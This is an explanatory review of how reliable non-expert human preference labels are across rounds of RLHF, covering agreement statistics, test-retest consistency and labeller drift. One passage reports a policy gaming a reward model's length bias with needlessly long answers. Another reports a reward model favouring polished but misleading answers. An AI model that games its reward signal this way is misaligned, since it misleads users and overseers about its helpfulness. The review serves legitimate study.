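# The quality of non-expert human feedback over many rounds of RLHF

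## What is iterative RLHF, and what does the quality of a preference label mean?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, a formula that scores the system's behaviour, and the system learns by trial and error to raise its score. Nobody knows how to write such a formula for a considerate reply or an engaging story. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes RLHF by the fact that people define the objective and keep refining it during training. The method's modern form dates back to work on learning from preferences in 2011, and ChatGPT made it famous. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) treats it as one of several training stages that follow once a language model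 has learned to predict text.

With language models, the feedback is usually a comparison. A labeller, someone a developer pays or asks to judge a model's outputs, reads two answers to the same prompt and records which is better, and sometimes by how much. That record is a preference label. Developers ask for comparisons because people find it easier to choose between two answers than to score either one accurately. Many of these labels come from non-experts, people without professional knowledge of the subject of the answers. Developers often collect more labels as the model changes, and the labels can get worse because the labellers have changed or because the answers have become harder to judge.

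### One round, step by step

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, describe the iterative version of the method. It starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the model in training is the policy. One round runs like this:

1. The developer draws a prompt and samples two answers to it from the current policy.
2. A labeller compares the two answers and gives a preference label.
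3. The developer adds the new labels to those from earlier rounds and fits a reward model to the whole set. The reward model is typically a copy of the language model with a new last layer, which outputs a single number, the answer's score.
4. The developer trains the policy to write answers that the reward model scores highly.
5. The new policy supplies the answers for the next round's comparisons.

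The score is not the whole target in step 4. Training maximises

$$r(x,a) - \eta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_0(a \mid x)}$$

where $r(x,a)$ is the score of answer $a$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the current policy's probability of writing that answer, and $\pi_0$ is the starting model's. The constant $\eta$ sets the price of moving away from the starting model. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the policy on the labels directly, but they need the labels all the same.

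Commercial practice is messier than the list. In his chapter on preference data, Lambert describes a typical six-week contract with a data vendor, with labels arriving in weekly batches. The first weeks are for calibration, and the developer expects to discard more of those batches. By week four or five, the data should be visibly improving the model. So in the early batches, the policy, the instructions and the labellers' understanding of the instructions may all be changing at once, and any of them could cause a change in the labels.

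Iterative RLHF collects new labels because the reward model has been trained only on answers from earlier policies, and training pushes the new policy towards different kinds of answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a simple example. Labellers tend to prefer longer answers, so the reward model learns to treat length as a sign of quality. The policy then produces needlessly long answers, which score well but help the user less. The shift between policies can be very large. Dong and colleagues cite a measurement from Anthropic's early work in which $\pi/\pi_0$, the ratio of the new policy's probability for an answer to the initial policy's, averaged more than $e^{25}$, or about 70 billion.

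Collecting more labels on the old answers does not solve this. According to *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the policy may still fall short of the best one even with unlimited labels on those answers, because a reward model that only approximates human judgement is most accurate on the answers it was trained on. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) warns that high accuracy on held-out comparisons of familiar answers does not necessarily lead to a better-aligned policy. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) shows theoretically that labels on answers closer to the current policy's reduce the mismatch, but it gives no rule for how many to collect.

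This argument relies on Dong and colleagues' model of the labeller as an oracle, a fixed function that returns preferences with the same probabilities in every round. Under that assumption fresh labels can only help, but a real labeller may tire, get better with practice, or slowly adopt other criteria. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists labels that change over time and unusual outputs from the policy as separate sources of error. Its remedies are calibration tasks and periodic audits for the changing labels, and new rounds of data collection for the unusual outputs. More rounds do not correct a shift in a labeller's standards, because they only collect more judgements from the same labeller.

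### From choices to scores

To fit a reward model, the developer needs a rule that connects choices with scores. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952:

$$P(a^1 \succ a^2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,a^1)-r(x,a^2))}}$$

The left side is the chance that a labeller prefers answer $a^1$ to answer $a^2$. If the scores are 1.2 and 0.4, the difference is 0.8, and the formula gives $1/(1+e^{-0.8})$, or about 69%. Scores of 11.2 and 10.4 give the same 69%, because only the difference matters.

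Fitting then adjusts the scores to make the observed labels as probable as possible. Each label adds a loss of $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice. In the example, a label for the higher-scored answer adds a loss of 0.37. A label for the lower-scored answer adds 1.17, and its gradient with respect to the score difference is more than twice as large. If the model already ranks the two answers correctly, a mistaken label therefore moves it further than a correct one does.

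A label for the lower-scored answer need not be a mistake, though. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats the 69% as the share of the population that prefers the first answer, and each label as one draw from that population. Two perfectly careful labellers would then agree on this pair only 57% of the time ($0.69^2 + 0.31^2$). The paper models carelessness by assuming that a labeller attends to some pairs and picks at random on the rest. If labellers attend to 80% of pairs, the first answer's expected share of the labels falls from 69% to about 65%. A developer who sees only the 65% cannot tell whether tastes are more evenly split or a fifth of the labels are random.

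### Four measures of quality

The simplest measure of label quality is accuracy against gold labels, the share of a labeller's choices that match a trusted reference answer. It works well when one of the answers contains a checkable fault, such as a wrong sum. Most preference comparisons have no gold label, because people may legitimately disagree. Where gold labels exist, people wrote them and may have made mistakes, so a labeller who chose correctly can be marked wrong. Accuracy also measures only whether the labeller picked the better answer of the two. Lambert points out that both answers can be wrong and the comparison can still be useful for training, so a labeller with perfect accuracy may have chosen many answers that contain false statements.

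Inter-labeller agreement is how often different labellers give the same item the same label. Measuring it requires no gold labels, but it requires at least two labels per pair, and ordinary RLHF data often has only one. *ResponseRank* (2025) used a dataset in which two people with relevant graduate degrees and two crowdworkers had labelled every pair. It kept one of the four labels at random to imitate typical data collection.

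Raw agreement flatters labellers, because two people tossing coins agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

with $p_o$ the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two labellers agree on 73% of pairs and each picks the left-hand answer half the time. Chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is $(0.73-0.50)/0.50 = 0.46$.

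Agreement can also give an estimate of accuracy, on strong assumptions. Let every pair have a right answer, let both labellers find it with the same probability $a$, and let their errors be independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2 = 0.73$$

which gives $a \approx 0.84$. (The equation has a second solution, 0.16, for two people who are nearly always wrong.) If the two are not equally good, the same 73% could come from one labeller at 95% and another at 76%.

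The weak point is the assumption that labellers make errors independently, because labellers who share an error agree on it. Suppose that in 20 pairs out of 100, the worse answer contains a confident falsehood that neither labeller can spot, and both choose it. They agree on all 20, so they need to agree on only 53 of the other 80 to reach 73 agreements overall. That corresponds to an accuracy of 79% on those 80 pairs and 63% on the whole set. Agreement is still 73% and kappa is still 0.46, but each labeller's accuracy has fallen by 21 points. Non-expert labellers are most exposed to this, since they lack the same knowledge and so tend to miss the same faults.

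Published kappas also need care because some cover only the labels left after filtering. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report 0.89 in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a dataset from NVIDIA. They collected three to five labels per pair, kept the three that agreed best, and dropped the pair if those three still differed widely. The 0.89 was calculated on the remaining labels. It is also a weighted kappa, which gives little weight to small differences in degree, so it isn't directly comparable to the 0.46 above.

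Test-retest agreement is how often a labeller gives the same item the same label on a second occasion. Liu and colleagues base a monitoring scheme on it because comparing labellers with an expert penalises them for honest differences of taste. The measure detects random labelling but misses consistent bad habits, so someone who always picks the longer answer will score 100%. A labeller who remembers their first choice will look more consistent than they are, and one who found the two answers about equally good may look careless. The measure is useful over many rounds because the answers are identical on both occasions. If the instructions have also stayed the same, a systematic change in the labels suggests that the labeller has changed.

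The last measure is agreement with the researchers who wrote the instructions. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) recounts from OpenAI's own paper that the company used this measure to screen labellers for InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. Agreement shows whether a labeller has understood the task as the researchers intended, but not whether the researchers were right, and on a medical or legal question they may be non-experts themselves. OpenAI also revised its guidelines during the project, and told labellers to put helpfulness first when labelling training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The same label could therefore match the researchers' wishes in one phase and go against them in the other.

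### Who supplies the labels now

Chalkidis read the public documents of six model families from five companies. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, and nine in ten had a university degree. Anthropic recruited prolific US crowdworkers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, without filtering them by agreement, and later added people from Upwork. The labellers were educated, but the prompts covered whatever subjects users or the labellers themselves chose, so they were presumably not experts in most of those subjects.

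Little public information exists about later models. The newest OpenAI and Anthropic documents in Chalkidis's sample are from 2025, and he found no account in them of whether or how the companies used human labels. Lambert also says the balance of human and AI preference data for the latest models is unknown. Any estimate of how much developers still rely on non-experts therefore has to draw on open datasets and press reports about the companies that sell labels.

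Developers have most clearly moved away from human labels on tasks that a program can check. In mathematics, logical reasoning and competitive programming, they reward the policy when its final answer is correct or its code passes the tests, a method known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Wang and colleagues note that developers who use this method still want human feedback where answers are harder to verify, such as in fiction.

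AI feedback, in which a language model judges the answers, has also replaced some human labelling. The model often judges against written principles, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI. According to Chalkidis, most of the alignment data for Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 came from models. For one stage of the earlier Qwen2, Alibaba repeatedly trained the model on answers that a reward model had picked as best and worst, without new human labels. Dong and colleagues did much the same in their open recipe because they could not afford human labellers. Some of the best-documented work on iterative training therefore involves no labellers, which limits what we can learn about them from the literature.

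For specialised subjects, developers have turned to experts. Wang and colleagues required a relevant degree for science questions, work experience for code and fluency for other languages. xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, laid off at least 500 of its generalist "AI tutors" in September 2025, according to Reuters' *xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Generalist AI Tutors* (2025), while planning a tenfold increase in specialists. An internal email quoted in Gulf News' *Elon Musk’s xAI cuts 500 jobs in Grok shake-up* said the company no longer needed "most generalist AI tutor positions". The team's work included sorting raw data, so the cuts are only weak evidence about preference labels. Experts also do much work besides comparing answers. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese report on the data supplier Mercor, describes professionals writing ideal answers and detailed criteria for grading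 other answers.

Credentials do not guarantee attention, either. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, one freelancer on such a platform said the client had sharply cut the time allowed per task and work that ran over went unpaid.

Non-experts still give feedback. The general-purpose part of HelpSteer3, which had the lower entry requirements, makes up 46% of its 40,476 comparisons. The worker featured in the Chinese report, a former journalist and marketer, spent one Mercor job rating chatbot conversations for tone and for how well the bot followed instructions. Mercor's average pay is about $105 an hour, but some general tasks, such as reviewing AI search results, pay about $50, according to Al Bayan's *الراتب 1000 دولار في الساعة.. لماذا يخشى أصحاب هذه الوظائف من المستقبل؟*. These jobs produce ratings and reviews rather than preference labels, but they require the same kind of judgement.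 Expertise also depends on the question, so a chemist who compares two legal memos is a non-expert labeller. Most likely, non-experts now do less of the technical and checkable work and keep a substantial share of the work on general conversation, tone and style, where gold labels are hardest to get.

Ordinary users also label answers, since ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two and asks which is better. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, argue that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions, but nobody pays them to be careful, and the platform can't plant gold questions among their prompts or make them repeat a comparison. Cai and Li instead measure attentiveness by drawing the two answers from a stronger and a weaker model. If attentive people prefer the stronger model's answer 70% of the time and a given user does so 60% of the time, they estimate that user's attentiveness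 at one half. This requires knowing the 70% figure, which they would get from a few dozen comparisons labelled by engineers or language experts.

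## How reliable are non-expert preference labels in a single round?

In studies of preference labelling, most of them for RLHF, two people comparing the same two answers typically choose the same one between 60% and 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This range is the baseline for judging whether labels get worse over many rounds. The individual figures are hard to compare because the studies used different labellers and tasks.

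### The early agreement figures

The oldest figures come from OpenAI. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked labellers from Scale AI to pick the best of four texts. One task was to find the happiest continuation of a book excerpt, and another was to find the best summary of a Reddit post. To check the labels, they took 100 queries that five labellers had each answered, and two of the researchers answered them as well. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, against 25% for random picks. Two labellers agreed 38% of the time on continuations and 46% on summaries. (The paper's main text gives those two numbers as the agreement between researchers and labellers. Its appendix, which describes the measurement in detail, gives 44% and 38% for that, and is probably right.)

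A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, showed labellers two summaries of a Reddit post at a time instead of four. Labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Both figures cover pairs from a single model before any RLHF training and exclude comparisons on which either person was indifferent. Across the training data, labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time.

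After its work on summaries, OpenAI trained InstructGPT to handle many kinds of requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the screened labellers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic compared their own choices with their labellers' on about 320 examples and found only about 63% agreement.

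In the table below, the number in brackets is a rough kappa, calculated by assuming chance agreement is 25% with four options and 50% with two.

| Study and task | Researchers with each other | Researchers with labellers | Labellers with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, happiest of four continuations | 62% (0.49) | 44% (0.25) | 38% (0.17) |
| Ziegler and colleagues, best of four summaries | 61% (0.48) | 38% (0.17) | 46% (0.28) |
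| Stiennon and colleagues, better of two summaries | 73% (0.46) | 77% (0.54) | 72% (0.44) |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, varied requests | – | – | 73% (0.45) |
| Bai and colleagues, open conversation | – | 63% (0.26) | – |

On Reddit summaries, the researchers' raw agreement rose from 61% to 73%, but their kappa hardly changed, so the rise came from having fewer options. The labellers did improve, as their kappa rose from 0.28 to 0.44 with each other and from 0.17 to 0.54 with the researchers.

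### Why the figures differ

Between those two studies, OpenAI changed how it managed its labellers. In 2019 it gave Scale written instructions and about 100 examples, and Scale filtered its freelancers with test questions on which several trusted labellers had agreed. In 2020 new labellers went through paid training, and on some comparisons they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. It answered labellers' questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest performers. It also had them write down what they took each summary to mean before they saw the post, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. These changes came together, so we can't tell from the two studies which of them raised agreement. Some of the rise is unsurprising, because OpenAI was selecting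 and training people to match its researchers.

A screening test probably isn't enough by itself to make labels reliable. For InstructGPT, OpenAI also hired a second group of labellers from the same vendors without giving them the test, and they agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, nearly five points more than the screened group, though the two groups may not have judged equally difficult pairs. For *HREF* (2024), a benchmark of how well models follow instructions, researchers tested 50 candidates on ten easy pairs and recruited 16 who labelled at least nine correctly. On the benchmark's own pairs, these labellers still agreed with each other only 67% of the time on average, with a range of 59.5% to 74.3% across eleven kinds of task. Their labels were for evaluating models rather than training them, but the labelling task was the same.

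Anthropic controlled its labellers much less. Bai and colleagues chose them by the quality of their writing, guessing that good writers would also judge well, and largely let them decide what "helpful" meant. They hoped that a large, varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked one. The 63% agreement may be a little too low, since they suspected that the 320 examples were unrepresentative because their reward model was several points less accurate on them than on the full test set. But they had already dropped every comparison where the labeller reported only the weakest preference, which should have raised agreement.

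Agreement between labellers depends on which outputs they compare as well as on who they are. Stiennon and colleagues report that researchers agreed with each other about 80% of the time when comparing a model's summary with a human-written one, but only about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same RLHF-trained policy. These researchers had set the task themselves, so a 15-point fall in agreement can come from the pairs alone. A developer who sees a fall of that size between rounds can't blame the labellers without further evidence.

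Some pairs of summaries have no right answer. In one of the paper's examples, a woman writes that she is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. One summary mentions both the dress and her trouble with her bridal party, but wrongly states that she has doubts about trying on dresses. The other accurately reports her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law, but leaves out nearly everything else. Seven labellers split four to three. Ziegler and colleagues found such trade-offs difficult to judge themselves. They suggested asking labellers to describe what is wrong with a summary instead of choosing between several, since two people who disagree about which problem is worst may still accept that the other has found a problem.

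### The same person, three days later

Test-retest agreement compares people's choices only with their own earlier ones, so it excludes differences of taste between people. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of it, from a study of whether people like a chatbot to use what it remembers about them. The study's 87 participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Three days later, ten of them repeated a total of 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They chose the same answer in 34 of the 46 cases (74%) where they had first called it "much better", and in 17 of the 29 (59%) where they had called it "slightly better".

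A 68% consistency rate is low for such a favourable task. The participants were judging answers to their own questions, so they needed no outside knowledge to choose, and the researchers had picked the pairs whose answers differed most. But with only 75 comparisons, the margin of error is about 11 points either way, and it is wider if a few of the ten participants were much less consistent than the rest. The gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. Even a small shift from "slightly better" to "about the same" counted as inconsistent, so some of the 24 failures may not be reversals.

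The researchers responded by testing their reward model only on strong preferences. That makes sense for a test, where a wrong label makes a correct prediction count as an error. For training, Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence labels were less useful than the others but still improved their reward model.

### Mistakes or real differences of opinion?

If people disagree with themselves this often, differences in values can't explain all the disagreement between people. It is harder to work out how much they do explain. OpenAI's researchers agreed about 95% of the time on summaries they had discussed with each other, which suggests that much of their usual disagreement came from things one of them had missed or criteria they had never spelled out. But some of that agreement may have come from people giving way to their colleagues.

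Collecting more labels per pair improves agreement but doesn't settle the matter. Stiennon and colleagues found that one labeller's choice matched a researcher's 72% of the time, and the majority choice of three labellers matched it 77% of the time. Independent mistakes would produce almost exactly this gain. On the earlier assumptions of a right answer and equally good labellers, agreement of 72% means that each person is right 83% of the time. The majority of three is right more often:

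$$0.83^3 + 3 \times 0.83^2 \times 0.17 \approx 0.92$$

The majority vote therefore matches a researcher about 78% of the time ($0.92 \times 0.83 + 0.08 \times 0.17$). But this calculation doesn't require that there be right answers. If 83% of people preferred one summary of each pair, every number would be the same, and the majority vote would overrule a minority rather than remove mistakes.

Bai and colleagues saw a similar averaging effect in training. Their largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the labellers did, even though it was trained on the labellers' choices.

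Researchers can also mistake a sound preference for a labeller's error. In a 2019 study by Ziegler and colleagues, labellers preferred the first three sentences of a text to a human-written summary for 89% of news articles and 97% of Reddit posts. The researchers suspected that labellers favoured copied sentences because these are usually accurate and copying is quick to check. With better-trained labellers, Stiennon and colleagues found that copying the opening did poorly on Reddit posts but still beat the human-written summaries of news. They then reread 20 news articles for which labellers had rated the opening sentences at least three points higher on a seven-point scale, and they agreed with the labellers. Thirteen of the human-written summaries had left out a key point, and ten had added information that wasn't in the article. The two studies differed in other ways too, but the 2019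 labellers seem to have been careless about Reddit and right about the news.

### Labels that express no preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that both explanations, labeller mistakes and different values, take for granted that labellers have a preference to report. Research on opinion surveys gives reasons to doubt this. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, gave essentially random answers. Survey researchers call these answers non-attitudes: the person has no opinion but answers anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Other people form an opinion on the spot, out of whatever the question brings to mind. For example, they judge a treatment differently if they hear that 90% of patients survive than if they hear that 10% die.

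A labeller may also have a firm preference but base it on the wrong criterion. For example, one person may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean comforting. Test-retest checks don't detect this or any other consistent habit, because the labeller repeats it on the retest.

Ghafouri and colleagues' evidence comes from ratings on 100-point scales, not preference labels. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, they found 44 cases where someone's ratings of the same reply to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points. One person scored a chatbot's routine greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases (57%) as non-attitudes, based on their own reading of the content and scores. Because they had selected all 44 for being inconsistent, the 57% doesn't show how common non-attitudes are. Ratings may also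 be less stable than choices, since someone who uses the scale differently from one day to the next could still pick the same answer out of two.

A second test used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. Some prompts asked for the same thing in different words, and on those pairs 17% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. But the wordings were not perfectly equivalent. The two reactor prompts had average ratings of 80 and 65, so some people may have been responding to a real difference in what the prompts asked for.

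The paper's most striking result is about what happens when a developer removes inconsistent labellers. For each person and each type of harm, such as self-harm or privacy, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the person's ratings within that type}}{\text{variance expected in a random set of their ratings}}$$

A ratio near 1 means a person's ratings vary as much within one type of harm as across all prompts. Removing the people with high ratios changed the majority verdict, harmful or not harmful, on 18.6% of prompts.

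Differences in values could also produce this result. The more consistent half of the labellers gave ratings 13 points higher on average, so the filter mostly removes more permissive people. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that inconsistency biases the data towards permissiveness, but their ratio never compares two ratings of the same prompt. Someone who considers every prompt about self-harm dangerous will get a low ratio, while someone who distinguishes a person seeking safety advice from a person seeking instructions will get a higher ratio and rate fewer prompts as harmful. The filter could therefore be removing careful judgement along with noise. In simulated panels of five, 17 prompts changed verdict when only the more consistent half voted, but 11 also changed when only the less consistent half did. Removing a random half of the labellers would show how many verdicts change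 because fewer people are voting.

Supporters of the rival view, pluralistic alignment, argue that developers should model people's different preferences instead of training on the majority's. That is the right remedy only if the differences are stable. A developer could test this by giving the same pairs to the same group twice. If each person sticks to their choices while disagreeing with the others, they have different values or have understood the instructions differently. If people contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other, there are no stable differences to model. Given the 68% figure, self-contradiction seems common enough for developers to check for it before modeling each person's values.

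Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and leave open whether filtering improves a reward model. Stiennon and colleagues tried a form of filtering on summaries, leaving out the labellers who agreed least with others, but it did not help. A developer also could not easily screen out such labellers in advance, because age, education, politics and personality predicted almost none of the inconsistency in PluriHarms.

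### Experts and non-experts

The two summary studies show that non-experts can learn a developer's standards. In 2019 labellers agreed with researchers 38% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 61% of the time. By 2020 the difference had disappeared. These results don't compare non-experts with subject experts, because the researchers were experts only in what they themselves wanted. Summarising a Reddit post about dating takes no special knowledge, and OpenAI had limited the posts to forums that the general public could understand.

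This kind of training can't supply knowledge of medicine or law. To measure how much that knowledge matters, subject experts and non-experts have to label the same pairs, as they did in the dataset that *ResponseRank* used. The baseline is how often the experts agree with each other. If two doctors agree on 75% of pairs and a doctor and a non-expert agree on 70%, lack of expertise accounts for only a small part of the disagreement.

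The Anthropic study gives indirect evidence that the gap is likely to be large when judging an answer requires checking facts. Bai and colleagues told their labellers that lying isn't helpful, but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking. The labellers often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. The reward model trained on their choices made three confident mistakes on a set of test comparisons, each time scoring a polished answer that contained misleading information above one that admitted ignorance. One of the polished answers gave the total number of US presidential electors as 270, which is the number a candidate needs to win. Labellers might have done better than the reward model here, because Anthropic's researchers had written the answer themselves and it was unlike anything in the training data.

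The gap is therefore probably small when everything a labeller needs is on the screen and the developer has explained what it wants. It is probably larger for factual and technical answers, which can look good to someone who doesn't check them. But a lack of expertise doesn't explain all of that larger gap. Anyone can click a link to see whether it is dead, and an expert paid by the task may also skip that check.

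## Do labellers become less reliable the longer they work?

The agreement figures so far describe labellers at one point in their work. Over months of RLHF, the same people may give thousands of labels, and their accuracy or criteria may gradually change. This is called labeller drift. Because agreement also falls when answers are harder to judge, researchers can measure drift only if the task stays the same. In RLHF the answers change every round, so most evidence on drift comes from other labelling tasks, such as describing photographs or classifying tweets.

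### Four ways a labeller can change

People get faster with practice, mostly early on, and they may get more accurate while they learn the task. In *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018), labellers sped up over about the first 25 tweets.

Fatigue slows people down and makes their decisions worse, and rest should at least partly reverse this. How much fatigue affects labelling is uncertain. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) describes a system that accounts for labellers' mood and tiredness, but the researchers found no measured figure for the effect of tiredness and had to assume one.

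A labeller may also work out what the developer will accept and do no more than that, which researchers call satisficing. The labeller then works faster, and quality falls towards the minimum the developer accepts. Unlike fatigue, satisficing should lessen if the developer demands more, so accuracy should rise.

Finally, a labeller's criteria may change over time even if they work just as carefully. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one person who scored texts for subjectivity noticed that a run of highly subjective texts made them rate the next ones as less subjective than they otherwise would have. Choosing between two answers instead of scoring each one should reduce this problem, since the earlier texts affect the judgement of both, but a labeller could still slowly give more weight to brevity, for example.

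| Process | Accuracy | Speed | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | Rises early, then levels off | Rises, mostly early | Rises if labellers learn the same standard |
| Fatigue | Falls during a session, recovers with rest | Falls | Falls |
| Satisficing | Falls towards the acceptance level | Rises | Falls, unless labellers use the same shortcut |
| Shifting criteria | Falls if the new criteria depart from the instructions | No clear change | Falls, unless everyone shifts the same way |

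A developer who sees labellers speeding up can't tell from that alone whether they have become skilled or careless.

### The largest study found little change

The best evidence that labellers stay reliable comes from image labelling. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) studied people who did three jobs on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In the first, 2,674 people wrote about 5.4 million short descriptions of parts of photographs over nine months. In the second, 2,179 people wrote roughly 830,000 questions about photographs, with answers, over three months. In the third, 3,913 people cast about 2.5 million votes over three months on whether those questions and answers were right.

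The analysis covers everyone who completed at least 100 tasks. A task was a set of 5 to 10 descriptions, 14 questions or 50 votes. Some people did far more than 100 tasks. The busiest 1% of description writers each worked the equivalent of about 45 eight-hour days.

| Job | People with at least 100 tasks | Accuracy at start | Accuracy at end | Average size of a person's change, up or down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
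| Descriptions | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% | 3.3 points |
| Questions and answers | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% | 3.1 points |
| Votes | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% | 3.1 points |

The largest average fall in accuracy was among the description writers, whose share of wrong descriptions rose from 2.1% to 3.4%. Hata and colleagues consider the change insignificant.

The researchers judged descriptions and questions by the majority vote of other labellers, and judged each voter by how often they agreed with the majority. This could have hidden a decline if all the voters had drifted together, because the majority vote would have shifted with them. To check, the researchers had new people vote again on 15,000 items six months later, and the majority verdict matched the original 99.3% of the time. They also judged 1,000 items themselves and agreed with the majority on 98.2%.

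Voters got faster while their accuracy held steady. Their average time per vote fell by about 25%, from 4.5 seconds to under 3.4, as we would expect with practice.

Some writers did start to take shortcuts that accuracy didn't reveal. The share of distinct word pairs fell from 82.4% to 78.4% in descriptions and from 60.7% to 54.0% in questions. About 7% of description writers and 2% of question writers resorted to stock phrases that suited almost any picture, which were still correct but less informative.

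Hata and colleagues tested whether labellers were working only as accurately as they had to in order to be paid, in an experiment with 1,134 people. Each task contained 58 descriptions to mark as right or wrong, including three whose correct labels the researchers already knew. The researchers rated each person on their last 30 answers to descriptions with known labels. They generally rejected work from people whose rating fell below a threshold, 96% for some labellers and 70% for others. Some people could see their rating and the threshold, while others learned only whether their work had passed.

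The threshold made no significant difference to accuracy. People who could see a 70% threshold averaged 93.6%, and those who could see a 96% threshold averaged 95.2%. But the threshold did affect who stayed. Of the 267 people who could see the 96% threshold, 200 stopped working once their rating fell below it, while almost everyone who could see the 70% threshold carried on even after falling below it. People apparently worked at their usual level and left when that wasn't good enough.

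The checks were deliberately obvious, though. One paired the words "a very tall sailboat" with a picture of a woman in a white dress. The experiment therefore shows that people kept paying attention when they could have done less, but it is weak evidence of how carefully they judged difficult cases.

If people are this steady, early work should predict later work. For question writers with at least 200 tasks, Hata and colleagues used each writer's average accuracy on the first five tasks to predict their accuracy over the last tenth of their work. The predictions were off by 3.4 points on average, compared with 6.9 points when they assumed that everyone was average. The first five tasks were a fairly large sample, since each person had written 70 questions and answers by the end of them.

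### Why preference labellers may be less steady

Checking whether a dog is catching a frisbee takes a few seconds and little thought, but a preference labeller may have to read two long answers, check their claims and decide whether a missing caveat matters more than a clumsy explanation. Hata and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to more complex work, such as editing an essay.

Their labellers could also stop whenever they were tired. OpenAI paid its summary labellers by the hour, and someone with a shift to complete has more reason to keep going. Evidence from radiology suggests that fatigue matters in demanding work. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. It also cites an analysis of 117,402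 reports by trainee radiologists. As the day went on, the trainees' drafts differed more from the final versions that senior staff had reviewed. The difference shrank somewhat around midday, but less so towards the end of the week. This partial recovery is what we would expect from fatigue, although these are experts doing a different task, and the second study measured changes to the text rather than diagnostic errors.

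Hata and colleagues would probably have missed a daily pattern like this, because they compared people by the percentage of their total work they had completed. The halfway point might come at the start of one person's working day and the end of another's, so averaging across people would hide a decline that happened every day and disappeared overnight.

The 100-task minimum is another reason for caution, because it excludes anyone who got worse and quit early. Only 5% of voters and 6% of question writers reached it, and the experiment showed that people do leave when their ratings fall. An older Mechanical Turk study, *Human-powered Sorts and Joins* (2011), has a similar problem. It found that people who did more tasks were slightly more accurate, although the amount of work explained less than 3% of the variation. If the more accurate people stayed longer, this result could appear even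 if everyone got a little worse with time.

This selection matters less to someone buying data on the same terms, because the people who did at least 100 tasks produced between 66% and 95% of the work, and their steadiness largely determined the quality of the dataset. It matters more to a developer whose contracts keep people working when they would rather stop.

### Evidence of decline

In a study of tweets, agreement between labellers fell sharply within a few weeks. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, had three students, all native speakers, label the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language. After training on 65 tweets, the students worked separately through seven batches of 500. Their agreement, measured by kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, with the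 steepest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, between the fourth and fifth. This version of kappa assumes that people who guess pick each of the five labels equally often, so any two students agreed on about 94% of tweets in the first batch and 68% in the last.

Abdulmumin and colleagues attribute part of the decline to students labelling without much thought. Early on, the students gave the same label to an average of 1.4 or 1.5 tweets in a row. By the last two batches, this had risen to between 1.7 and 1.9, and it rose most clearly for two of the three students. Those two also gave five or more identical labels in a row more often from the fifth batch onwards, which is when agreement fell most.

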